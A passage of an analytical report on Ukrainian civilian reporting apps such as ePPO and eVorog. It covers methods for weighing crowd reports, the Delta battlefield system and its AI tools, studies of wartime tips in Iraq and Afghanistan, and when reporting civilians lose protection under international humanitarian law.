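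Asking several language models to read the same civilian message doesn't add witnesses either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the models share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. Giving the reports to an analyst doesn't automatically solve the problem, because people can count information from a common source twice, as they did in experiments Bara cites.

### Working out whom to believe

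The drone example assumes a known accuracy rate for each observer. Usually, neither these rates nor the truth of each report is known, so *truth discovery* methods estimate both together.

An early method for combining reports came from medicine. Patient records contain errors, and often there is no correct answer to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway, from the pattern of agreement and disagreement between observers. Wang, Kaplan and colleagues (2012), in *On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing*, applied the approach to public reports of problems such as litter or damaged roads. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored their work.

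Their method gives each person two unknown rates. One is the chance of reporting something that is there, and the other is the chance of reporting something that isn't. It then repeats two steps:

1. Using the current guess at everybody's rates, calculate the probability that each claim is true. This is the same arithmetic as in the drone example, except that each person has their own percentages.
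2. Using those probabilities, estimate everybody's rates again. People whose claims now look true get better rates.

The process stops when the numbers hardly change, which took fewer than ten rounds in one simulation. In another, 80 percent of the visitors reporting litter in a park were reliable. The method missed less litter than simple vote counting, an improvement of around 20 percent when enough people visited.

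Truth discovery can select an answer that only a minority of sources give. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya and one lists it as Hawaii. A majority vote selects Kenya, but truth discovery selects Hawaii because the source that lists it agrees with the others more often on the other politicians and so gets more weight.

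To do this, the software needs a track record for each source. In the simulation that settled within ten rounds, each of the 50 participants averaged 250 observations, while the average ePPO user has sent about five reports. Litter also stays in place, so many visitors can report the same piece, while a drone may pass only three or four people who have the app. Truth discovery is probably more useful for eVorog's few frequent reporters, or for rating whole groups of users, such as everyone in one district.

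The Dawid-Skene method works fairly well against liars who act alone. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve people labelling products, two of whom were adversarial. With five labels per product, the method recovered the right answer 94 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for majority voting. If someone is wrong more often than chance, the method can learn to count their answers as evidence against what they report.

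Coordinated false reports can mislead the software. Suppose three honest residents report the columns they see, while six accounts controlled by one person all report the same 20 invented columns. Because the six accounts always agree, the software rates them as reliable and gives their next claim more weight. It may also rate the honest residents as unreliable because they didn't report the invented columns. Consistent with this, *RDPP-TD* (2025) compared five ways of combining reports under collusion, and all five became less accurate when the share of malicious participants rose to 60 percent. A shared rumour can produce the same false agreement among honest people.

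Wang, Amin and colleagues, in *Using Humans as Sensors*, tried to correct for rumours. Their program, Apollo, grouped similar Twitter posts into claims and used follows and retweets to estimate who tended to repeat whom. If a person often repeated a source, the program gave little weight to that person's agreement with it. The researchers tested Apollo on posts about petrol supplies after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012. More than 90 percent of its highest-ranked posts were true, compared with less than half of the original collection.

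The paper also explains why checking identities doesn't solve the problem. If Bob posts that a street is flooded, the system can prove that he sent the message, but not that he saw the flood himself rather than hearing about it from Sally. A Diia login has the same limit. Apollo could partly compensate for this limit because Twitter shows who follows whom, but ePPO has no such list. The paper left deliberate collusion to future work. More recent methods, such as the one in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree* (2026), add a discount for correlated sources to the Dawid-Skene approach, but they still have to identify which sources are correlated.

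### ePPO and Griselda

ePPO's route forecasts depend on all these stages, but its developer has not explained how the software groups reports, whether it corrects for sound delay, or whether users with good records count for more. The software must make some allowance for error, because raw compass bearings would produce a very untidy map. A ten-minute forecast also has to assume something about future turns, and Shaheds often change course. It is therefore safest to read the forecast as an area that should widen with time, even if the map shows a single line.

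Griselda was an earlier Ukrainian attempt to process much more varied material automatically. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* (2023) lists its sources as satellites, drones, social networks, media and hacked enemy databases. Neural networks and other automatic modules helped process the information, which then went to Delta and to applications such as Kropyva, an artillery program. Fedorov said information took 28 seconds to pass through the system.

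Griselda's developers also described four levels of verification, but did not say what these were. Twenty-eight seconds is too short to fly a drone to a village, so the checks on the fastest reports must have consisted mostly of comparisons with data the system already held. A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels only about 230 metres in that time, so the delay would hardly matter. A report that was already an hour old when it arrived would be a bigger problem.

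The developers said that Griselda contained no data on the positions of Ukrainian forces and never would, so Russia could not learn those positions by breaking into it. Without that data, however, Griselda could not detect on its own that a civilian had reported a Ukrainian tank by mistake, and another system or a soldier had to catch the error.

### Delta in 2026

Delta is much larger, and people still do much of the fusion. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) that Ukrainian troops add more than 8 million objects to Delta's map every month and that the system carries over 75,000 video streams a day. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched the process at a command post and described it in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* for The New York Times. Software marked a running Russian soldier with a red frame on a drone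 video. A duty officer then entered the coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the map, visible to every unit nearby.

*Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says each map object has a classification, an image and information about its source, so a soldier can contact whoever reported it. Bara's argument supports keeping this record of sources, because an analyst who sees that three marks come from the same person can count them once. The analysis does not mention a probability for each object. Without one, a mark based on a single phone call could look as certain as one based on ten minutes of video.

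Delta keeps old data, which lets users combine sightings over time. A commander told Méheut and Konovalova that scattered sightings often meant nothing individually, but the software once combined them and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. Another officer showed them a howitzer's record, which listed the time of its first sighting and every attack on it since.

Several AI tools work in or alongside Delta, and they do different jobs:

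| Tool | What it does | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers | Finds enemy equipment in video | In use |
| Delta's AI assistant | Answers questions about how to use Delta | Open to all users |
| SPECTR | Answers commanders' questions using Delta and other software | About to enter testing in August 2026 |
| Marichka | Compares forces and models possible plans | Tried only on test data by July 2026 |

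Avengers does the most to turn raw material into entries. In October 2025, the defence minister said that automatic detection in Delta took 2.2 seconds on average and was 70 percent accurate for individual pieces of equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. That could mean that it found 70 percent of the vehicles and left the rest off the map, or that 70 percent of its detections were right and the rest added objects that aren't there.

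Delta's AI assistant draws on the system's documentation and now handles about a quarter of the queries that users submit through its web window, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*. It can explain how to plot a route, but it doesn't weigh sightings. SPECTR is closer to being able to do that. Marichka starts from an already fused picture of the battlefield and helps plan what to do. TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* reports that Marichka's makers want to cut brigade-level planning from 6–12 hours to minutes.

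Text processing is the least certain part. CSIS reported in late 2024 that Delta's developers planned a tool to extract information from text and turn it into map objects. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* reports that they had already begun adding video and text processing that year. Neither report gives an accuracy figure for text. Russia seems to have put less into this work, since CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes its military text analysis as secondary and experimental.

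### Where civilian reports enter

There is good evidence that civilian reports have gone into Delta. Yaroslav Honchar helped found the volunteer group that created it. He told Méheut and Konovalova that during the defence of Kyiv in 2022 he combined tips from civilians who had watched tanks pass their houses with other intelligence to find weak points in the Russian advance. Later that year, The Japan Times (2022) reported that "even vetted bystanders" could use Delta to share details about Russian forces. According to CSIS's survey of Ukrainian military AI, Delta also digitises information from informants in occupied territory who use government apps and chatbots.

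eVorog is probably one of those chatbots, although CSIS doesn't name it. There is much weaker evidence that software merges eVorog reports with other data before anyone reads them. Officials say that people check at least some of the reports, and "digitises" could mean that an officer types a sighting into the map. Griselda's published list of sources includes social networks but not the reporting chatbots. Griselda may have received sightings that people posted publicly, but there is no evidence that it received eVorog reports directly.

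eVorog and ePPO also seem to need different kinds of fusion. eVorog received about 120 reports a day in the spring of 2025. Even if every report became a map object, they would make up less than 0.05 percent of the 8 million objects that troops added each month a year later. Spread over the occupied territory, 120 reports a day is about one for every 1,000 square kilometres, so two people will rarely report the same vehicle on the same day. Fusion for eVorog therefore mostly means matching one civilian's report with a drone video or a satellite image. ePPO can receive many reports of a single drone within minutes, so it depends much more on software that can tell whether three reports came from three witnesses or are copies of one report.

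## How much have civilian reports contributed to military results?

Nobody has published a count of the Russian vehicles, drones or missiles that Ukraine hit because a civilian reported them. Ukrainian officials have made large claims without explaining how they arrived at them. Journalists have described a few strikes that followed civilian reports. The best statistical work concerns Iraq and Afghanistan.

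### What Ukrainian officials have claimed

The Security Service made the most specific claim. Ilya Vitiuk, then its cyber chief, said that the 100,000 messages to its chatbot had led to "several hundreds of effective hits" on large convoys and the death of more than one Russian general. The agency's summary of his interview is inconsistent about the scale. In its opening lines, the agency credits the chatbot with destroying hundreds of units of equipment, but a large convoy can contain dozens of vehicles, so several hundred effective hits should have destroyed more than that unless most hits destroyed only a vehicle or two.

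If "several hundreds" means 300 to 900, between one message in 330 and one in 110 led to a hit. That isn't necessarily a poor yield, since many people may report the same column and some messages concern looting or collaborators. But Vitiuk gave no dates, places or generals' names that anyone could check against known Russian losses. His officers also checked the reports against drone and satellite data, which may have shown some of the same convoys.

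In November 2024 Kateryna Chernohorenko, a deputy defence minister, wrote on Facebook that ePPO helps to "close the sky by 80%". Ukrinform's *EPPO app helps Ukraine close sky by 80%* and Perepechko's *The “ePPO” application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%* repeat the figure without a definition or a method.

It does not match the interception rate. Perepechko writes that Russia launched 2,023 attack drones in October 2024, of which air defences destroyed 1,185, or 59 percent. Another 738 were "lost", which usually means they vanished from tracking because of jamming or a crash. Counting those as successes brings the rate to 95 percent.

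The 80 percent could also be the share of interceptions in which an ePPO report played some part. That would be about 950 drones in October alone, and the ministry would surely have stated such an impressive result plainly. More likely, the figure is the share of the country with enough users to report something overhead. Ukrinform also reports that Chernohorenko said the app helps to cover 80 percent of the sky, and it links the figure to the app's popularity, with 600,000 downloads and 200,000 active users. On that reading, the figure measures where someone could send a report, and it would be the same even if no report had ever helped to hit a target.

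ePPO's developers may have better figures. In March 2023 one of them, Andriy Kosyak, said that they had some information on how many targets air defences had shot down thanks to the app, but he refused to share it, according to Media Center Ukraine's *The “ePPO” app has already been downloaded by 330,000 Ukrainian* (2023). That November his colleague Hennadiy Suldin said that the system had saved hundreds of lives, Media Center Ukraine reported, but he did not explain how he had calculated this. Doing so would require knowing where each missile would have landed, who would have been there, and whether the crew would have missed it without the app.

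Ukraine keeps much better records of its drone strikes. According to the President of Ukraine (2026), drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and the military records every strike because units earn points they can exchange for equipment. That is about 2,250 strikes a day. eVorog was receiving about 120 reports a day that spring, so even if every report had led to a separate strike, those strikes would have equaled only about 5 percent of the drone strikes. But this count treats a single soldier and a warehouse full of vehicles as one target each, and civilians in occupied towns are more likely to know about the warehouse.

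### Strikes that followed a report

In September 2022, residents of Russian-occupied Kherson used eVorog to report a warehouse where Russian forces kept military vehicles, and a strike destroyed it the next day, according to The Economist's *How a chatbot has turned Ukrainian civilians into digital resistance fighters* (2023). The article adds that strikes also hit buildings used as barracks. This account is better evidence than the official totals because it links a reporting channel to a type of target, a place and a result. But it doesn't name the building or explain how anyone established that the report prompted the strike.

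Euromaidan Press' *Russian bases destroyed in occupied Kherson, Nova Kakhovka* (2022) describes a similar case. A resident posted that a machine-building plant in Kherson held about 20 tanks, several rocket launchers and some newly arrived lorries, and that people were asking for a strike. At 2:13 that night, a local Telegram channel reported a Ukrainian strike, which the Ukrainian military had not confirmed when the article appeared. It is unclear whether this is The Economist's warehouse. The month and city match, but the resident posted this message publicly, where Russian officers could also read it.

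In both cases, the timing is weak evidence that the report led to the strike. Ukraine was regularly firing guided rockets at Kherson that autumn, and residents were constantly sending reports, so almost any strike on a Russian base would have followed a report about it. If the strike came only a few hours after the message about the plant, the planning may well have started before the message. Evidence that the target was not on Ukraine's list until a civilian reported it would be stronger.

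Ukraine has good reason not to publish such cases. The Economist notes that confirming the use of civilian intelligence could lead Russia to retaliate against civilians. The lack of documented strikes is therefore only weak evidence that few took place. But officials also have no reason to publicise failures, such as a drone sent to an empty field because of a civilian report.

The defence of Kyiv in 2022 is perhaps the most persuasive example, though no one can trace a particular strike to a particular tip. Yaroslav Honchar, who helped create Delta and used it to combine residents' tips with other intelligence, told Méheut and Konovalova that within days Ukrainian counterassault troops were striking weak points in the Russian advance and forcing Russian troops to pull back. He has a stake in this account, but the circumstances support it, since Russian positions changed by the hour and much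 of the Ukrainian army still relied on paper maps and radio. It is impossible to say how much the tips added to the other intelligence, and Russian supply failures and Ukrainian artillery also helped stop the advance.

### Tips in Iraq

Statistical studies can compare hundreds of places and weeks, so a well-chosen anecdote is less likely to distort their findings. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) was the first such study to measure the flow of tips directly. Shaver and Shapiro used digitising software to read weekly numbers off graphs in declassified briefings, which covered 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008.

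Coalition and Iraqi forces collected tips by email, in person and through dozens of telephone hotlines. The national hotline received more than 5,000 calls a day, but three out of four were harassment or death threats, apparently in part because insurgents were trying to tie up the lines. The researchers therefore counted only the tips that the authorities classified as useful. The median province received 24 such tips a week.

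Shaver and Shapiro tested whether people informed less after Coalition forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. They compared each week's change in useful tips with the previous week's change in civilian deaths in the same province. Simply comparing violent provinces with peaceful ones would mislead, because they differ in many other ways. The main comparison included only civilians killed accidentally in combat. Whether a bullet or bomb hits a bystander is largely chance, so these deaths are closer to a random experiment than deliberate killings are.

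Each additional civilian killed by Coalition forces was followed by about 0.8 fewer useful tips in the next week (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 1.1), and each one killed by insurgents by about 0.5 more (0.1 to 0.9). In the median week in which insurgents killed civilians, they killed four, which would bring in about two extra tips. The reaction to Coalition killings looks stronger, but the difference could be due to chance. As a check on the method, tips were compared with the following week's accidental deaths and showed almost no relationship, as expected if the method works.

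These results show that civilians report more or less depending on how each side treats them, but not what their tips achieved. For that, Shaver and Shapiro rely on examples, such as a tip that led to the discovery of more than 450 anti-tank mines, and on internal documents. One Coalition counterintelligence unit attributed all of its operations to tips. But the units that described their use of tips were probably the ones that found them useful.

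### Phone towers and attacks

*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) measured violence but not tips. At the start of 2004, less than 10 percent of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile coverage. New towers could have helped insurgents, who used phones to coordinate attacks and detonate bombs. They could also have helped residents report insurgents from home, without being seen talking to a soldier.

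The researchers combined the locations and start dates of 2,416 towers with military records of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces between 2004 and 2009. The network's builders told them that land disputes and slow officials often delayed towers unpredictably. The unpredictability matters because if companies had waited for the fighting to subside before building, violence would have fallen near new towers even if phones made no difference.

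Across 63 districts, about two additional towers in a month predicted 1.1 fewer attacks the next month, a drop of 10 percent from the average. The effect faded after about two months. A local comparison looked at attacks around 1,859 towers in the 120 days before and after each one began operating. Towers that brought coverage to new areas cut attacks there by about 40 percent from the average, while towers that reinforced existing coverage had no clear effect. If a general improvement in security explained the drop, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower.

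Most of the local reduction was in roadside bombs. Mortar and rocket attacks rose slightly around the towers that added the most new coverage. Insurgents may have switched to weapons they could fire from a distance, out of sight of residents with phones.

The study's main limitation is that phones also let the Coalition track insurgents and intercept their calls. Shapiro and Weidmann argue that interception helps find senior insurgents who operate over a wide area, so it should reduce violence across a district but not especially around a new tower. Tips from neighbours should reduce violence in both places, which is what they found. The effect was also largest in Sunni areas, where informing in person was most dangerous. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and they acknowledge that they had no data on tips or interceptions to test it.

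Cellphone coverage may have the opposite effect elsewhere. Shapiro and Weidmann discuss an earlier study of Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, in which new coverage was associated with slightly more armed conflict. Better coverage may have helped news of violence get out, or governments there may have been unable to act on what people told them.

### From tips to bombs in Afghanistan

Neither Iraq study tested whether tips led to military results. Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025) tested this link in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, using 97,006 records of information from civilians in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. The records cover hotline calls, conversations with soldiers and reports from regular sources, but not intercepted communications.

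Troops found and cleared more roadside bombs in the weeks after a district produced more tips about them. The researchers estimate one additional bomb for every 12 such tips. However, their regression coefficient of 0.041 bombs per tip works out to about one bomb for every 24 tips, so the figure of 12 may be an arithmetic error. More tips also preceded more arrests, raids and discoveries of weapons.

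The estimate is of *additional* bombs, which partly addresses the objection that troops would have found them anyway. A randomized experiment would be more convincing, because soldiers who patrol a district more often may both hear more tips and find more bombs. Controlling for recent fighting and lasting differences between districts only partly removes this problem.

These numbers don't apply to Ukraine. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan hid among civilians, and neighbours often knew things that aircraft couldn't see. Buried bombs also stayed in place for days, and the Coalition could send soldiers to dig them up. Russia's army has tanks and radars that show up on satellite images, and Ukraine can't send a patrol to a house in occupied Melitopol. The closest parallel to those neighbours is a resident of an occupied town who knows which school the soldiers sleep in.

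### What would have happened without the report?

A civilian report changes the result only if radar, drones or other sensors would have missed the target or found it too late. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how large the difference can be between how often civilian reports are used and how often they change the result.

Suppose Russia launches 100 drones, military sensors detect 90, and crews shoot down 80 percent of all detected drones. Without civilian reports, crews shoot down 72. If civilians report 70 of the 100, including seven of the ten that the sensors missed, crews know about 97 drones and shoot down about 78.

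| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Drones shot down without civilian reports | 72 |
| Drones shot down with civilian reports | about 78 |
| Share of those 78 that a civilian had reported | 72 percent |
| Increase in drones shot down because of the reports | 8 percent |

An official could truthfully announce that civilians had helped with 72 percent of the interceptions, although their reports had led to only six additional ones, which are still valuable. The example leaves out the extra time a crew may have to get into position when a civilian reports a drone two minutes before radar finds it. It also leaves out the harm from false reports.

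This comparison probably gives different results in different parts of the war. In occupied towns far behind the front, civilians can report what is inside buildings, and a barracks or warehouse may stay in place long enough for a day-old report to be useful. A few reports from these towns could contribute more than thousands about vehicles in open country.

At the front, the value of civilian reports has almost certainly fallen since 2022. Many residents have left, and thousands of drones now watch a strip several miles wide around the clock. An officer told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to open fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. A drone can follow a moving column for those few minutes, which a civilian who saw it pass usually can't do. Bad weather and jamming still create gaps in coverage, but soldiers with their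 own drones will fill most of them sooner than civilian reports sent through a chatbot can.

Air defence is different because drones and cruise missiles cross hundreds of kilometres of countryside where no reconnaissance drone is watching. Kosyak's argument that people may see what radar doesn't still holds there, although military acoustic sensors now cover some of the same gaps. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX* that Russia launched 5,635 drones at Ukrainian cities and civilian targets in September 2025, and that Ukraine intercepted 87 percent of them. Even a small contribution from civilian reports would matter at that scale, because one percentage point of the interception rate is about 56 drones a month.

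### The data that would settle it

The interception rate alone cannot show what ePPO contributes. It rose from 84 percent in August 2025, but crews, weapons and Russian tactics also change from month to month. Welsch notes that the rate also varies greatly between regions, but comparing regions with many users to regions with few would not isolate the app's effect. People are more likely to install the app where Russia attacks often, so the regions with the most users may also be the hardest to defend. The Iraqi phone towers made a better test because the timing of their introduction had little to do with the fighting.

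For ePPO, the most useful record would list when radar, acoustic sensors and civilians each first detected a target, and what happened to it. If the Air Force keeps such logs, it could replay past attacks without the civilian reports, which would be much safer than switching the app off in some districts during a real attack. Analysts could then count the tracks that would have started later or not at all, and compare how often crews hit targets when they had more or less warning.

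To measure how much eVorog and the Security Service's chatbot have contributed, analysts would need to know whether each reported target was already on Delta, whether anyone attacked it because of the report, and whether the attack succeeded. They would also need to know how many drone flights and shells were used on reports that proved wrong. Delta stores the source of each sighting and the history of attacks on each target, so some of this information probably exists.

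Ukraine could publish national totals without revealing who reported what, but it may prefer to wait until the war is over, and records could be lost by then. When Shaver and Shapiro asked the US government for tip data from the whole Iraq war, officials said they could not locate the records for some years.

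## When does a civilian who reports lose legal protection from attack?

Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a civilian who reports enemy forces loses protection from attack only if reporting counts as taking "a direct part in hostilities", and only "for such time" as the participation lasts. The protocol does not define direct participation or specify when it begins and ends, and lawyers disagree about both.

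The best-known definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL. Between 2003 and 2008 it held five meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts. The experts could not agree on every point, so the ICRC published its own position, which its legal adviser Nils Melzer (2009) set out in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The document does not bind states, but lawyers on both sides of the debate use its three tests. Michael Schmitt, for example, uses them although he rejects some of the ICRC's other conclusions.

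### The three tests

An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three tests:

1. *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to hinder a party's military operations or weaken its forces, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
2. *Direct causation.* The act causes this harm directly, or forms an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
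3. *Belligerent nexus.* The purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and against another.

Any adverse effect on military operations, however small, meets the threshold of harm, and the harm doesn't have to happen as long as someone could reasonably have expected it. Melzer gives the example of sending tactical targeting information for an attack.

Direct causation excludes far more people. The ICRC requires the act to cause harm in a single step, so planting a bomb counts but assembling or storing it does not. A civilian's report causes no harm until someone else fires, but the test also covers acts that are an integral part of a coordinated operation that directly causes harm. In a drone strike, the person who marks the target and the radio operator who passes on the order both participate directly, although neither launches the missile. So does one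 of several lookouts at an ambush, even if the ambush would have succeeded without that person. Someone who cooks for soldiers at the front does not participate directly, even though the soldiers couldn't fight without food.

The nexus test is about the purpose of the act, and the person's motives usually don't matter. Civilians can lose protection even if an armed group forces them to fight, and so can children. Robbing a bank during a war doesn't meet the test if the robbery isn't meant to help either side.

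### What a direct participant loses

The enemy may attack a civilian who is participating directly as if that person were a soldier. Harm to that civilian also no longer counts under the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose Russian forces plan to strike an air-defence battery and expect to kill six civilians nearby. If two of the six are participating directly, the planners have to weigh only four deaths. They also have no duty to choose a weapon or a time of day that would spare those two.

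However, the planners would have to know about the two people to leave them out of the count. A missile crew hundreds of kilometres away can't tell who in a Ukrainian town is pressing a button in an app. The loss of protection matters much more when a soldier is on the same street as a civilian who is reporting.

Even when a civilian has lost protection, the ICRC's position is that an attacker may use only as much force as is necessary in the circumstances. The experts argued at length about whether soldiers must capture a participant when they safely can, but Melzer records that none of them claimed soldiers could lawfully kill a person when there was manifestly no military need to do so. Killing someone at a checkpoint who has already handed over the phone would seem to be manifestly unnecessary.

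### Four people who supply information

The table shows how the tests apply to four people. The first two answers assume the ICRC's reading of direct causation.

| Person | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Direct participation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePPO user who reports a missile in flight | Met | Met | Met | Yes |
| eVorog user who photographs a barracks that Ukraine strikes the next day | Met | Uncertain | Met | Depends on how closely the photo is tied to a particular strike |
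| Sentry user who reports a warplane | Met | Met | Not met | No |
| Premise contributor who doesn't know about a military client | Sometimes met | Often doubtful | Exception for people who are unaware | No |

### ePPO: a missile in flight

Soon after ePPO launched, Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, a US major who teaches the law of armed conflict, applied the three tests to it in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022). They conclude that a user who reports a missile meets all three.

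Schmitt and Biggerstaff argue that, to meet the threshold of harm, a report only has to be likely to hinder Russian operations, even if the gunners already know about the missile or have nothing that can reach it. On causation, they point to the Kalibr missile of 22 October 2022, which a crew reportedly targeted a few seconds after receiving data from the app. Crews have so little time that a useful report has to lead almost directly to a shot. Schmitt and Biggerstaff consider the belligerent nexus self-evident because the developers designed the app to counter Russian air attacks.

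Hathaway and colleagues want stronger protection for civilians who take part in crowdsourced war, but they reach the same conclusion about ePPO. They note that the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* lists a "member of a ground observer corps" as an example of a direct participant. In the Lieber Institute's *A State's Legal Duty to Warn its own Civilians*, the military lawyer Dan Maurer also calls Schmitt and Biggerstaff's analysis "correct on the law".

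A civilian can lose protection even by sending a redundant report. ePPO has received about 100,000 reports a month on average, and Russia launched 5,635 drones in September 2025. If that month was typical, there were about 18 reports for every drone, and the last few can have added very little to what the gunners knew. The ambush example still covers the eighteenth person to report a drone, who is like one of many lookouts, because nobody knows in advance whose report will matter.

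The ICRC's treatment of self-defence supports a better objection. Melzer explains that defending oneself or others against violence that IHL prohibits does not meet the nexus test. Otherwise, a person who resisted an unlawful attack would become a lawful target by doing so. Someone who reports a Russian drone flying towards a block of flats could argue that they were defending the residents.

Schmitt and Biggerstaff do not discuss this argument, and it probably fails in most cases. Melzer's examples are people resisting looting, rape or murder by marauding soldiers. An ePPO user usually can't tell whether a missile is heading for flats or for an airbase, and the app sends the report to the gunners either way.

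ePPO users can also report explosions. Reporting an explosion where a missile has already landed doesn't help anyone shoot the missile down, so it may not meet the test of direct causation.

### eVorog: a barracks struck the next day

Hathaway and colleagues describe users of both ePPO and eVorog as instantly relaying the location of Russian forces for immediate targeting, and conclude that both groups plainly participate directly in hostilities. That description fits ePPO well, but it is less convincing for eVorog, because staff have to interpret a photograph and may check it before a commander decides whether to strike.

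The main legal distinction is between tactical intelligence, which soldiers use in a particular operation, and more general information about the enemy. In 2008, the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia included sending military information "for the immediate use of a belligerent" among its examples of direct participation in hostilities. Hathaway and colleagues point out that it did not include all gathering and sending of military information. Israel's Supreme Court had gone further in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, counting anyone who collects intelligence on the army as a direct participant.

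Direct participation in hostilities depends on whether an act is part of a specific operation or only adds to an army's general ability to fight. In Melzer's example, people who load bombs onto an aircraft for a raid participate directly even if the aircraft takes off the next day and the crew chooses the target in flight.

Suppose the Ukrainian military has already decided to strike a barracks in an occupied town and asks which of two school buildings the soldiers sleep in. A resident who answers with a photograph is helping to carry out that strike, and so participates directly in hostilities even on the ICRC's reading. If the resident sends the same photograph unprompted, it seems closer to general intelligence, because staff might add the building to a list, send a drone to look at it and choose it from many targets. The digital ministry's request for the locations of Bastion missile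 systems falls between these cases, because the ministry asked for a type of target without naming a planned strike.

Ukraine's strike on the barracks can't settle the question either, because the test is what someone could reasonably have expected when the resident sent the photograph. Ilya Vitiuk's figures for the Security Service's chatbot suggest that at most about one message in 110 led to a hit. A clear picture of an occupied barracks is presumably much more likely to lead to one than the average message, but the resident still can't know whether anyone will act on it.

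People also use eVorog to report looting and violence against civilians. A photograph of a looted shop, sent as evidence for a prosecutor, doesn't hinder military operations and so isn't direct participation. But a soldier who sees someone photographing the street can't tell which kind of report the person will send.

### Sentry: warning people under the flight path

In the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022), Schmitt accepts that Syria's Sentry warning system could harm the attacker. If fighters in a building receive a warning and take shelter, the strike fails to kill them, and the warning is a direct cause of that failure.

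Schmitt argues, however, that Sentry users do not meet the nexus test, because the objective purpose of their reports is to protect civilians. He compares them to someone who telephones the civil defence authorities about an air raid. The call might also help soldiers take cover, but it would be absurd to make the caller a lawful target for that reason. Additional Protocol I gives special protection to civil defence workers and to civilians who answer an official appeal and do civil defence work under the authorities' control. In Schmitt's view, it would make little sense to protect those people and allow attacks on Sentry's observers.

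The protocol's rules apply to wars between states, and the Syrian conflict was mainly a civil war, so in Syria they support his conclusion only by analogy. But the underlying argument about purpose doesn't depend on those rules, and it seems right.

Schmitt gives the example of a baseball bat, which is normally for hitting a ball but becomes a weapon if someone attacks a soldier with it. Likewise, a person who deliberately uses a warning app to alert an air-defence unit is participating directly in hostilities.

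Someone who presses the ePPO button only to protect the next village probably still loses legal protection from attack, because their motive doesn't count. The app has warned its users of attacks since 2023, but the same press also sends data to the gunners, so the report has a military purpose as well as a protective one. A separate button that alerted only civilians would give the same person a much stronger claim to keep legal protection.

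### Premise: a contributor who doesn't know

A Premise contributor who measures Wi-Fi signals for an undisclosed military client may be serving a military purpose while thinking the work is market research.

Schmitt first explains that such a contributor might lose protection because lack of hostile intent normally makes no difference and the data could only help one side's forces. He then compares the contributor with people whom IHL clearly protects. If an army tricks or forces civilians into leaving a city along the road that the enemy needs, they may block the enemy's advance, but the enemy can't treat them as targets. Melzer makes an exception for civilians who are "totally unaware" of their role in the hostilities, such as a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in the vehicle, because they aren't really taking part.

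Schmitt therefore concludes that people who collect data participate directly in hostilities if they know, or reasonably should know, the data's purpose and their acts also meet the other two tests, but not if they have no reason to know that purpose.

The words "reasonably should know" make Schmitt's test stricter than the ICRC's exception. Suppose an app offers someone five dollars to walk along the fence of a military base and photograph every aerial. A naive contributor may be totally unaware of the purpose and so keep protection under the ICRC's wording, but would lose it under Schmitt's because the task should have made them suspicious. The ICRC's version is fairer to the contributor, but Schmitt's is easier for a soldier to apply, because the soldier can see what the person is doing but not what they know.

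Most Premise tasks would not raise this question. Reporting food prices has no direct link to an attack, and mapping mosques and banks probably adds only to an army's general knowledge of a town. The proposed monitoring of mobile signals comes closest to direct participation, because it could help soldiers locate a particular phone.

### Are direct participants the exception?

DeGroote (2025), in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, holds that civilians who use reporting apps participate directly in hostilities only in exceptional circumstances. He recognises that Schmitt and Biggerstaff disagree, but does not argue the point at length because his main concern is what states owe the users.

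The best argument for his view is about causation, and it is a strong one for the eVorog chatbot. Most reports to eVorog are not tied to a planned attack. Many describe something that has already moved, repeat what a drone has seen, or concern crimes instead of targets. If the law treated all of them as direct participation, the word "direct" would exclude almost nobody who sends military information.

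The argument is weak when applied to ePPO. People ordinarily use the app to report a missile in flight to those trying to shoot it down, and the report reaches them in seconds. Anyone who calls this exceptional would have to explain why an ambush lookout participates directly in hostilities and an ePPO user doesn't. DeGroote and Schmitt and Biggerstaff may reach different conclusions partly because DeGroote mostly discusses eVorog, while Schmitt and Biggerstaff discuss only ePPO.

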